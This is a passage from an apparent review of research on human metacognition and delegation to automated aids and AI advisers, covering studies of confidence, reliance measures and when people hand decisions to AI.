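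Withholding answers improved accuracy. Students who wrote their own answers got 47% right when they had to answer every question. When they could leave blanks, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the moderate incentive and 88% under the high one, but they also withheld some right answers.

The second experiment deliberately impaired metacognitive knowledge. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney.

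| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, confidence and being right | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Gamma, confidence and volunteering | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Response criterion | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Right when forced to answer | 28% | 12% |
| Right among volunteered answers | 75% | 21% |

The students controlled their answers in much the same way on both kinds of question, but this hardly helped on the deceptive ones. They needed 50% of their volunteered answers to be right to break even. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a comparison set of ordinary and very difficult questions on which students got 11% right when forced to answer. On that set, 63% of volunteered answers were right, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure.

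These results show that knowledge can fail while control stays almost intact. They provide much less evidence about the opposite case, because hardly any students had poor control. In the first experiment, the lowest gamma between confidence and volunteering for any student was 0.68. The students could easily leave an answer blank and knew exactly what a blank was worth, so an operator deciding whether to hand over a contact may well do worse.

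Rating confidence first might also have prompted the students to act on it. In the second experiment, half of them took the test with optional answers before the one with forced answers, and the main results were the same. But these students needed less confidence to volunteer an answer (0.56 on average, against 0.75 for the others).

*No Special K!* (2007) proposes type 2 signal detection as an alternative to this framework. In its first experiment, people answered questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, under a small or large penalty for errors, then gave their best guesses for the questions they had skipped. With those guesses, researchers can calculate how well people's choices to answer separated right answers from wrong ones. But someone who ignores accurate doubts gets the same low score as someone whose doubts are uninformative, so separating knowledge from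 control still requires confidence ratings, which the second experiment collected.

People can also control their answers by making them vaguer, as when an operator reports "a small craft" because she isn't sure it is a fishing boat. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the framework to this choice, and their preliminary results suggest that people make it strategically as well.

### Deciding when to stop looking

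An operator also exercises control when she decides she has looked at a display for long enough. McAnally, Morris and Best (2017), in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, studied this with ten novices and displays modelled on military and air traffic screens. Participants looked at four symbols, the screen went blank for two seconds, and they then had to say which symbol had come back with a different colour, shape or direction. In some blocks the computer fixed the viewing time at between 1 and 15 seconds. In others participants stopped when they thought they had looked for long enough to reach a target accuracy, which ranged from 40% to 90%.

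Participants judged their chances before the change appeared and again after answering. The later judgements distinguished right from wrong answers much better, accounting for about 28% of the variance in correctness, compared with about 6% for the earlier ones. The weakness of the earlier judgements is a problem for control because the decision to stop looking depends on them.

Participants looked longer when the target was higher, so they were controlling their viewing time. But they scored better than they needed to on the lower targets. Either they kept looking after they believed they had reached the target, which would be a failure of control, or they underestimated how much they had already taken in, which would be a failure of knowledge. The blocks with fixed viewing times favour the second explanation, because participants still underestimated their accuracy there, by 12 percentage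 points compared with 10 when they set their own pace.

In the self-paced blocks, the researchers counted the target as the participant's judgement, which assumes that she stopped when she felt ready. The evidence would be stronger if participants had also made an independent judgement in those blocks.

At targets of 70% or less, self-paced participants also needed about three seconds more to reach the same accuracy. McAnally and colleagues suggest that monitoring one's own learning slows it down. Uneven viewing times might explain part of the gap. Accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a mixture of short and long looks produces lower average accuracy than the same total time divided evenly. If monitoring adds three seconds, that is a long delay for tasks that take only a few seconds.

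### Knowledge loss and control loss

Koriat and Goldsmith also drew a profile for individual students. They used a student's forced answers and confidence ratings to plot a curve of how she would have done at every possible criterion, given what she knew. They then marked how she actually did, to show how she used that knowledge.

The same comparison applies to delegation. The ship's operator was right on 51 of the 60 contacts she was sure about and 19 of the 40 she was unsure about. Suppose an aid is right on 75% of contacts of every kind.

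| What she does | Contacts right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 70 |
| Hands over 20 sure and 20 unsure contacts | 34 + 9.5 + 30 = 73.5 |
| Hands over everything | 75 |
| Hands over exactly the 40 unsure contacts | 51 + 30 = 81 |
| Knows all her errors and hands over exactly those 30 | 70 + 22.5 = 92.5 |

In the second row, she keeps 40 sure contacts and gets 34 of them right, keeps 20 unsure ones and gets 9.5 right, and the aid gets 30 of its 40 right. Handing over the 40 unsure contacts is the best she can do with the confidence she has, because the aid beats her when she is unsure (75% against 47.5%) but not when she is sure (75% against 85%). If she actually scores 73.5, her total shortfall of 19 contacts has two parts:

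control loss = best score her confidence allows − actual score = 81 − 73.5 = 7.5

knowledge loss = score with perfect knowledge of her errors − best score her confidence allows = 92.5 − 81 = 11.5

The example is invented, and it makes several assumptions:

- The aid is as accurate on the contacts she would get wrong as on the rest. An aid that shared her errors would rescue fewer of them.
- She decides whether to hand a contact over before seeing the aid's answer.
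- The sure and unsure contacts she hands over are typical of their groups, so she would have got 85% and 47.5% of them right.
- All errors are equally bad, and handing over costs nothing.
- Her confidence is the same as it would be without the aid.

Nobody knows all of their own errors, so no training could recover the whole knowledge loss. The loss also depends on the aid's accuracy. If the aid were right 90% of the time, her best policy would be to hand over every decision and score 90. Perfect knowledge of her own errors would raise her score to 97, so her knowledge loss would be only 7, even though she would know her errors no better than before.

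A control loss can arise from handing over the wrong contacts or the wrong number of them. The operator who hands over 20 contacts she is sure about and 20 she is unsure about has the right number, but her choices follow her confidence only weakly. The gamma correlation between being unsure and handing over is 0.33, far below the values for Koriat and Goldsmith's students. If another operator has the same confidence and accuracy but hands over only ten contacts, all ones she is unsure about, her gamma is 1, the maximum, but she scores 72.75, a control loss of 8.25. She follows her confidence but sets her criterion badly, which can't be detected from control sensitivity alone.

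Real scores would also vary by chance. An operator expected to get 73.5 of 100 contacts right will often score four or five higher or lower, so one set of 100 gives only a rough estimate of a loss of 7.5.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Research on AI advice has its own ways of dividing up such losses. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate relying on the AI too much or too little from relying on it in the wrong cases. In their set-up, a person has her own answer and the AI's and picks one. Her reliance level is how often she picks the AI's answer when the two differ. They compare her score with three others:

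- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who works out from the available information which answer is more likely to be right in each case.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal decision-maker if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

This gives two losses, as fractions of what the ideal decision-maker gains over the baseline:

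reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

The method can be adapted to the operators by treating the share of contacts they hand over as their reliance level, and "sure" or "unsure" as the only information available. The baseline is then 75 and the benchmark 81. The operator who hands over 20 sure and 20 unsure contacts has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 7.5/6 = 1.25. The operator who hands over ten unsure contacts has a reliance loss of 8.25/6 = 1.38 and no discrimination loss. Both losses are above 1 because both operators score below the baseline.

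Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission questions and suggested that explanations hadn't helped because they made people over-rely on the advice. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this caused very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would have helped little.

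In another study, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have improved how much they relied on the AI, but not their ability to tell when to rely on it.

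The distinction between discrimination loss and reliance loss does not match the one between knowledge and control. In the example above, both losses are failures of control, because the benchmark is based only on what the operator knew. In the reanalyses, the benchmark could be based on everything about the case. Guo and colleagues also estimated it by treating the experiment's own data as the full truth, which gives an upper bound. When every case is different, the benchmark decision-maker effectively knows the right answer. For the operator, that benchmark would be 92.5 instead of 81, and her knowledge loss would count as discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together to avoid this problem, but the groups still reflected the facts of the case and not what the person knew.

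They acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging the AI's chances of being right, misjudging one's own, or judging both correctly and not acting on it. Reliance loss can come from a wrong idea of how good the AI is overall. Their measure shows what kind of mistake people make, but finding out why requires other data.

A simpler approach is to count how often people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The measurement review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. The first part is knowledge and the second is control, so a single score for appropriate reliance combines them.

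Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two ratios. People answer on their own, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether a person who ended up agreeing with the AI had followed it or had thought the same all along. The ratios leave out cases where the two agreed from the start:

relative AI reliance = share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

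relative self-reliance = share of cases in which the person kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them by design. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%, which means that people switched to correct advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. They seem to have stuck with their own answers in about seven disagreements out of ten, whether the advice was good or bad, although Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests they were slightly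 better at telling good advice from bad. The two ratios need to be read together, because someone who rarely changes their answer will have high self-reliance even if they can't recognise wrong advice.

Participants were right on only about 55% of the reviews when they judged alone, so they had little basis for deciding when to switch. Schemmer and colleagues also point out that answering first changes the task. It reduces over-reliance, but it may also anchor people to their first answer, which could explain why they switched so rarely.

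Neither ratio can separate knowledge from control. Suppose the operators choose between two classifications, see the aid's answer and follow it on the same contacts they would otherwise have handed over. The last row of the table adds an operator who is also right on 70 contacts and unsure about 40, but whose doubts barely predict her errors. She is right on 43 of the 60 contacts she is sure about and 27 of the 40 she is unsure about.

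| | Score | Knowledge loss | Control loss | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the aid on all 40 unsure contacts | 81 | 11.5 | 0 | 70% | 73% |
| Follows it on 20 sure and 20 unsure contacts | 73.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 45% | 62% |
| Follows it on 10 unsure contacts | 72.75 | 11.5 | 8.25 | 18% | 93% |
| Has nearly useless doubts, follows the aid on all 40 | 73 | 17.5 | 2 | 43% | 61% |

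The operator with nearly useless doubts has almost the same ratios as the one who follows the aid on 20 sure and 20 unsure contacts. One of them needs better knowledge of her errors, and the other needs to use the knowledge she has. (The small control loss in the last row arises because the aid is more accurate than this operator even when she is sure, so she would do best to follow it every time.)

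Sensible choices that turn out badly also lower the ratios. An operator who follows the aid when she is unsure about a contact is making the right choice, but the aid will be wrong one time in four. Even the operator who makes the best possible use of her confidence reaches only 70% and 73%.

### When apparent control failures have other causes

Koriat and Goldsmith could treat a mismatch between confidence and choice as a matter of control because they had fixed what a blank was worth. An operator who hands over a contact doesn't know for certain what she will get, and she may care about things other than accuracy. By her own lights, she should hand a contact over when

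*p*′(aid) − *p*′(self) > *e* + *r*

Here *p*′(aid) and *p*′(self) are her own estimates of how likely each is to be right. The term *e* is the extra effort of handing the decision to the aid, which is negative if doing so saves her work, and *r* is how much she values making the decision herself. Both are in units of accuracy, so an *r* of 0.10 means she would give up 10 percentage points of accuracy to keep the decision. The split into knowledge loss and control loss assumed that *e* and *r* were zero and that her estimate of the aid was correct. If any of these is false, some of the loss attributed to control has another cause.

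She may be wrong about how accurate the aid is. If she thinks it is right on only 45% of contacts, she should keep every contact, even those she is unsure about. She would score 70, and the calculation would show a control loss of 11, although her choices follow from her belief. It would help to tell her the aid's record, but not to urge her to act on her doubts.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task, and participants chose each time whether to accept its output or act on their own. The researchers measured participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy separately from their self-confidence. Beliefs about the AI were the main influence on delegation, but among people with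 the same beliefs about it, those with more self-confidence delegated less.

Participants also revised those beliefs at about half the rate the evidence justified, and they carried them over from one task to the next. Someone who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. An operator who moves from a task the aid does well to one it does badly might therefore delegate too much for a while, even if her self-knowledge and control are sound.

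Effort can have a similar effect. *e* is positive if the operator has to fill in a form to hand a contact over and then check the result. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that much of the effort people save by using AI goes into planning what to delegate and verifying what they get. Handing over the contacts she is unsure about brings a gain of 27.5 percentage points. If doing so is more trouble than that gain is worth to her, she is right to keep them. She might also hand over contacts she is sure about to save time when the display is busy.

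People may also want to stay responsible for a decision even when they trust the aid. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded trust and delegation separately in 392 trials. People who reported high trust still kept control in 79% of cases, by checking the AI's work or rejecting its help. People fully delegated despite low trust in only three trials. Keeping control therefore doesn't show either distrust or a wish for responsibility, since it may be sensible to check a system that one trusts but doesn't consider perfect. A better approach is to ask people directly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people's trust in AI agents separately from how far they wanted the AI to lead and whether they thought automation would take away the value of doing the task themselves.

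| Possible cause | What to measure | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the aid | Her estimate of the aid's accuracy on each kind of contact, before she chooses | Her choices fit her estimates, and change when she learns the aid's record |
| Effort | The time and work involved in keeping, handing over and checking a contact | Her choices change when handing over becomes easier, with accuracy the same |
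| Wish to stay responsible | How much more accurate the aid has to be before she gives up a decision, when handing over takes no effort | She keeps contacts that she expects the aid to classify better |
| Poor control | All of the above, and her confidence | Her choices don't fit her confidence even after allowing for the rest |

A researcher has to measure *e* and *r* separately from the choices they are supposed to explain. Otherwise any choice could count as good control, because some value of *r* would always justify it.

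The operator who hands over 20 sure and 20 unsure contacts makes two kinds of mistake, keeping some unsure contacts and handing over some sure ones. Keeping an unsure contact makes sense only if *e* + *r* is more than 27.5 points, and handing over a sure one only if it is below −10, meaning that she gains something by giving the decision away. A fixed like or dislike of delegating can't explain both. Either *e* + *r* or her beliefs about the aid vary from contact to contact, or her control is poor. If all the contacts she handed over were large vessels, for example, she may believe that the aid is excellent with large vessels and bad with small ones, which could be found out by asking her a single question.

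Confidence judgements are noisy, which can make control look worse than it is. If she says "sure" and feels less certain a minute later, she may hand the contact over for a good reason that isn't recorded. Koriat and Goldsmith suspected something like this when volunteering followed confidence less closely on the deceptive questions. Asking for confidence twice on some of the contacts would show how much it drifts. If her second rating often differs from her first, we can't expect her choices to match the first perfectly either.

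## Why do people delegate the wrong cases to automation?

In several experiments, people who could hand cases to an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they kept many cases they then got wrong. The evidence only partly supports the best-known explanation, which is that people lacked the metacognitive knowledge to tell which cases they would get wrong. They also delegated too rarely even when they felt unsure, and sometimes they misjudged the AI rather than themselves.

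### Delegating images to an AI, and the reverse

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had people classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Each photograph came with ten possible classes, each shown with its name and 13 example pictures. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, one of the better image classifiers when the first study took place in August 2018. The participants were 449 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

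One group classified every image. A second group could also pass an image to the AI. The researchers told this group how accurate the AI was but never showed them its answers, and a right answer earned five cents whether the person or the AI gave it. A third group classified every image too, and the researchers later used its answers to simulate an AI that delegates to people. The AI gives each answer a score that estimates its chance of being right. Whenever the score fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the simulation used the person's answer instead.

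| Who decides | Images right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can delegate to people (simulated) | 87.0% |
| Perfect delegation | 89.9% |

The last row counts an image as right if either the person or the AI got it right. People who could delegate scored 2.4 points higher than people working alone, out of a possible gain of 18 points, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). The simulated AI gained 10 of a possible 13 points, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

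The last row also implies that people and the AI tended to fail on the same images. The AI must have been right on about 64% of the images that people got wrong, compared with 82% of those they got right.

In practice, someone who received only the images the AI found hard might tire of them. The simulation doesn't capture this, because people in the third group classified all 100 images without knowing which answers would count. The AI's scores were still useful for delegation in a later study with low-resolution images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people alone got 48% right, but simulated delegation by the AI reached about 63% at the best threshold. People who could delegate got 51% right and handed over only 7.6% of the images.

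### Strategy, willingness or knowledge?

People might delegate badly because they haven't thought of a good strategy, don't want to use the AI, or don't know which images they will get wrong. To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues ran a second study in which 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Based on earlier tests, they expected people to be more accurate than the AI on images rated 4 and less accurate on the others, so a sensible rule was for people to answer the images they rated 4 themselves and delegate the rest. One group chose freely, one received the rule as advice, and for the last group the computer applied the rule automatically.

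| Group | People | Images delegated | Images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Enforcing the rule added 2.7 points (*p* = 0.048). Explaining it added 1.9 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

To test the role of control, this design took the delegation decision away from people. Under the enforced rule, their certainty ratings alone determined who classified each image, so a bad strategy or a dislike of the AI should no longer have lowered performance. If poor control had been the main problem, people should have come close to 89.9%. They reached 77.5%, which would mean that poor control accounted for 2.7 points of the loss and poor metacognitive knowledge for 12.4.

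The rest of the data seemed to fit. People delegated the images they felt less certain about, whether or not they knew the rule, and those who learned the rule delegated more than twice as much as those who chose freely. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people were willing to use the AI and followed their own sense of difficulty, but that this sense was wrong for hard images. In the published abstract, they describe the participants as acting "rationally in an internally consistent manner" and keep the 2021 manuscript's explanation that people lacked "metaknowledge", their term for metacognitive knowledge.

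### Does the evidence show a lack of knowledge?

People had some knowledge of their own accuracy. Of the images they kept, the free-choice group got 43% right at a certainty of 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. They could have used these ratings to delegate much better than they did, since an AI with 77% accuracy would usually have been the better choice at every level below 4.

Enforcing the rule seems to have changed people's certainty ratings, so it may not show how useful the original ratings were. For an image that 45% of people could classify, the researchers' regressions give an average certainty of about 2.8 under free choice and 3.2 under the enforced rule. The researchers suggest that people reported a 4 to stop the computer from taking the image away. The scores fit this suggestion. People under the enforced rule kept about two-thirds of the images. If they had got 87% of those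 right, the AI would have needed to get only 59% of the rest right for a total score of 77.5%. That is implausibly low, because the AI was right on 64% even of the images people got wrong. More likely, a 4 was a weaker sign that people were right when reporting it was the only way to keep an image.

A rough calculation gives the joint score that the free-choice group could have reached with its original ratings. The group kept 87% of the images and got about 75% of those right. They were right 87% of the time when they rated an image 4, and perhaps 60% of the time otherwise, so the images they both kept and rated 4 must have made up about half of the total. If they had kept only those, and the AI had got 75% of the rest right, the joint score would have been about 81%. The control loss would then be about 6 points and the knowledge loss about 9. Knowledge would still be the larger problem,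 but by less than the enforced rule suggests.

Fügener and colleagues' other main argument is that people's delegation and certainty are random on hard images. On the 59 images that at least 70% of people working alone had got right, people delegated the harder ones more often. On the other 41, neither delegation nor certainty was clearly related to difficulty. But the researchers measured difficulty by the share of people who got an image right, and a dog breeder may find an image easy that most people find hard. To delegate well, she needs to know whether she herself will get it wrong.

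Suppose that on every hard image, people who would get it wrong delegate it 25% of the time, and people who would get it right delegate it 10% of the time. These people have some knowledge of their own errors, yet the delegation rate would fall only from 22% on an image that 20% of people can classify to 16% on one that 60% can. The slope of delegation rate against accuracy would be −0.15. The first study's estimate for hard images was 0.03 (standard error 0.10), so the data rule out anything close to perfect self-knowledge, which would have produced a slope of −1, but they don't rule out the partial self-knowledge in this example.

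The figures for each level of certainty don't settle the question either, because they combine easy and hard images. Certainty could predict accuracy just because everyone is sure of the easy ones. A direct test would check whether each person's certainty separated her right answers from her wrong ones among the hard images alone. Some of the data for that test doesn't exist, because people never classified the images they delegated, so nobody knows whether they would have been right.

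### Delegating too little

The claim that people were willing to use the AI is also open to question. Half of the free-choice group delegated eight images or fewer out of 100. They may have overrated themselves in general, doubted the AI or wanted to make the decisions themselves. If participants did inflate their ratings under the enforced rule, that would suggest they wanted to make the decisions themselves.

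In a more extreme example, a third study, with 289 people in February 2021, showed half of the participants their own answer, the AI's answer and the right answer after every image. This feedback made almost no difference. People with feedback got 54.4% right and delegated 12.4% of images, while people without it got 53.4% right and delegated 12.0%. Participants' certainty still tracked difficulty only on the easier images.

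In both groups, the median participant delegated one image out of 100. Most participants would have scored much higher by delegating every image to the AI, which was 77% accurate, and this requires no knowledge of individual errors. The researchers warn that Mechanical Turk workers were more careless during the pandemic, and they avoid comparing these scores with the earlier ones. But carelessness doesn't explain so little delegation very well, because delegating took one click, the same as a careless answer, and would have earned more on average.

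### Explanations that lowered confidence

If weak self-knowledge causes bad delegation, improving it should lead to better delegation. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested this with explanations of how an AI makes its predictions. They recruited 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of apartments from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the real listing price.

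Half of the agents first saw plots of how each feature tended to raise or lower the AI's predictions, made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The others saw no explanation. All of them then estimated how often they and the AI would be accurate, and decided whether to delegate each of four apartments to the AI. They saw the features of three apartments before deciding, but not those of the other one. Afterwards they predicted the prices of all four, so the researchers could see how they would have done on any they had delegated.

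| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on apartments delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

Overconfidence fell mainly because confidence fell. The small rise in accuracy could be chance (*p* = 0.22), and beliefs about the AI's accuracy didn't change significantly. Even the agents who saw explanations did worse than the AI would have done alone, with an average error of €113,524.

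Lower confidence alone would explain some of the improvement, because the AI was so much better than the agents that delegating any extra apartment would usually have helped. But if the agents without explanations had delegated 54% of their apartments instead of 41%, with the same average errors as before, the overall error would have fallen by about €45,000, whereas the actual difference was about €151,000.

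Agents could have had lower error on the apartments they kept without becoming better at recognising their errors. If a general loss of confidence led the ship's operator to hand over the 40 contacts she is unsure about, her accuracy on the rest would rise from 70% to 85%, even though she was no better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. The agents may also have delegated because of a general loss of confidence. They gave only one confidence judgement for the whole task, so their resolution is unknown.

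Von Zahn and colleagues also had agents decide on some apartments without seeing the features, to check whether explanations had simply taught agents to predict prices. They found no sign of this, since explanations did not change the errors agents made on the apartments they kept blindly. But without explanations, agents' errors were about €139,000 larger on apartments they kept after seeing the features than on those they kept blindly. With explanations, their errors were about €35,000 smaller on the apartments they had seen than on those they kept blindly. Most of the benefit of explanations therefore came from agents no longer choosing worse than they would have blindly.

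This comparison is based on only 77 apartments that agents kept without seeing the features, and a few expensive apartments can dominate an average error in euros. The group with explanations may also have been given easier apartments by chance. That would explain why the AI's error was smaller on the apartments that group delegated, while there is no obvious reason why better self-knowledge would reduce the AI's error.

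### Better calibration or better resolution?

The second study measured confidence case by case. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, and kept 152 after excluding inattentive ones. Each participant saw 30 loans, half of which had ended in default, and predicted whether each had been repaid, using details such as income, job title and loan size. For every loan, participants rated how likely they and the AI each were to be correct before deciding whether to delegate.

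Explanations again reduced overconfidence, from 11.8 to 4.2 points. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of loans that participants and the AI together got right rose from 63.2% to 66.0% (*p* = 0.042).

To study resolution, the researchers separated the loans that at least 70% of people in an earlier test had predicted correctly from the rest.

| | Easier loans | Harder loans |
|---|---|---|
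| Accuracy in the earlier test | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without explanations | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with explanations | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Confidence fell on both kinds of loan but more on the harder ones, so the gap grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points. On loans that participants saw only after deciding whether to delegate, confidence fell by about the same amount for both kinds. These results suggest that participants used the loans' details to judge themselves, and that a general loss of confidence isn't the whole explanation.

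The improvement is small, however. Accuracy differed by 34 points between the two kinds of loan, and participants' confidence still reflected very little of that difference. They also became more underconfident about the easier loans. On the harder ones, people in the earlier test had done slightly worse than chance, so some of these loans were probably misleading, like the deceptive questions in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment. As in the image studies, the researchers measured difficulty by other people's performance, so the result doesn't show that participants got better at recognising their own errors.

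The effect on delegation gives somewhat stronger support. The AI was right on a little under 70% of the loans, and people in the earlier test were right on about 56%, so delegating another 5.6% at random would have added less than one point to the joint score. Even if all the extra loans had been harder ones and the AI had got 70% of them right, the gain would have been 1.3 points. The observed gain was 2.8 points, so better selection of which loans to delegate probably contributed, unless chance inflated the result.

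Von Zahn and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Among the estate agents, improved calibration accounted for about 23% of the rise in delegation and 38% of the fall in errors on the apartments they didn't delegate. Among the finance workers, changes in case-by-case confidence accounted for roughly all of the rise in delegation and 57% of the improvement in the joint score.

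These percentages are less certain than the main effects because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but couldn't randomly assign calibration. The percentages therefore depend on assumptions about what else the explanations changed. Explanations also raised the estate agents' trust in the AI by almost one point on a seven-point scale, which accounted for 31% of the rise in delegation but not for its greater effectiveness. Another problem is that the calibration score subtracts an agent's actual accuracy from her confidence, so large errors worsen both her calibration and her results. The two would be related even if calibration had no influence on delegation. The statistical method is meant to remove such links, but randomly assigning explanations doesn't guarantee that it does. Using case-by-case confidence, as in the loan study, avoids this overlap.

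Explanations seem to have worked mainly by showing people that the AI reasoned differently from them. Among the finance workers, confidence fell clearly only in those who saw less similarity between the AI's approach and their own. This effect could be risky, because an AI that relied on spurious patterns could also make competent people doubt themselves. The researchers didn't test a bad AI or control how similar its approach seemed to each participant.

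### Who needs self-knowledge most?

*Know Thyself* (Taudien, Walzner and colleagues, 2024) measured the metacognitive efficiency of 51 people who received advice from an AI. In the study, people who were better at the task needed higher metacognitive efficiency to improve their results with the AI. This makes sense because someone much less accurate than the AI can follow it almost every time, while someone about as accurate has to work out which of their own answers to keep.

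*Knowing (Not) to Know* cites this study as evidence that people with high metacognitive ability delegate more appropriately. But the participants received advice and could weigh it against their own answers, which is easier than delegating a case without seeing the automation's answer. Taudien and colleagues call their study exploratory, and measures of metacognitive efficiency are too unreliable for a sample of 51 people to show much about individual differences.

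### Misjudging the aid

People can also delegate the wrong cases because they misjudge the AI. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where people carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next, the AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning tasks and 90% of image questions. Participants did ten trials of each task and saw the AI's answer and the correct one after each trial. If a participant's beliefs had matched the AI's accuracy on the previous task, her initial estimate of its accuracy on grammar questions would have been 9 to 12 points higher after the image questions than after travel planning. She would then have been more likely to delegate grammar questions to an AI that did worse than guessing on them.

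According to the article's abstract, self-confidence reduced delegation among people with the same beliefs about the AI, but according to its introduction, it didn't. Participants rated their ability to do the task in general, not their chance of getting the next question right. A weak effect of these ratings would therefore be little evidence of whether people delegate the individual questions they feel unsure about.

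Self-confidence seems to matter more clearly when people decide whether to ask for help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people wrote event plans and could request advice from a generative AI. Requests were associated with lower self-confidence and higher confidence in the AI. This is a correlation, and event plans have no single right answer that could be used to check whether the people who asked for advice were the people who needed it.

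In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied delegation among 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and played 24 matches with AI teammates. The AIs could answer questions without anyone's approval. A wrong answer could cost points and barred the whole team from the question. A team could prevent this by muting an AI, but only between questions, and the mute lasted for the rest of the game. The researchers recorded 387 of these decisions.

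The teams were fairly good at deciding when to mute their AIs. Eight of the nine scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs active throughout, and those eight captured 79% of the largest possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, lost points by muting too much. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it, and teams muted more on topics where the AIs struggled, such as music.

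Timing was harder. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average. (Gor and colleagues also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit these figures, because early mutings that rare could have moved the average by less than two questions.)

Late muting isn't necessarily poor control, because players have no reason to mute an AI until they have seen it make some mistakes. The best moment to mute is calculated with knowledge of every question and every answer the AI would give. A fairer comparison would be with the best policy available to someone who had seen only the questions played so far. The gains are also estimates, since nobody can know whether a human player would have answered correctly if an AI hadn't interrupted.

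## How does self-confidence affect whether people follow automated advice?

People who see an aid's answer before they decide usually follow it less when they feel sure of themselves. They can weigh the answer against their own judgement, which they can't do when they hand a case over without seeing the aid's answer. But they also follow a good aid more than a poor one, so self-confidence is not the whole explanation. In several experiments, people gave a good aid too little weight and were less accurate than the aid alone.

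### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) proposed that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability, and do the task by hand when the reverse is true. The idea came from experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. A time-series model based on operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence, plus a fixed bias for each operator, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in how much they used the controllers. Trust and self-confidence may explain less of the variance than these figures suggest, because such models can also use an operator's behaviour on earlier trials to predict what she does next.

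A rival view is that people judge only themselves and look for help whenever they feel unsure, however good the help is. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021) draw a similar account from research on metacognition, and add that people who lack confidence are more likely to follow advice that conflicts with their own view.

One equation can express both views:

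log odds of following the aid = *a* + *b* × trust − *c* × self-confidence

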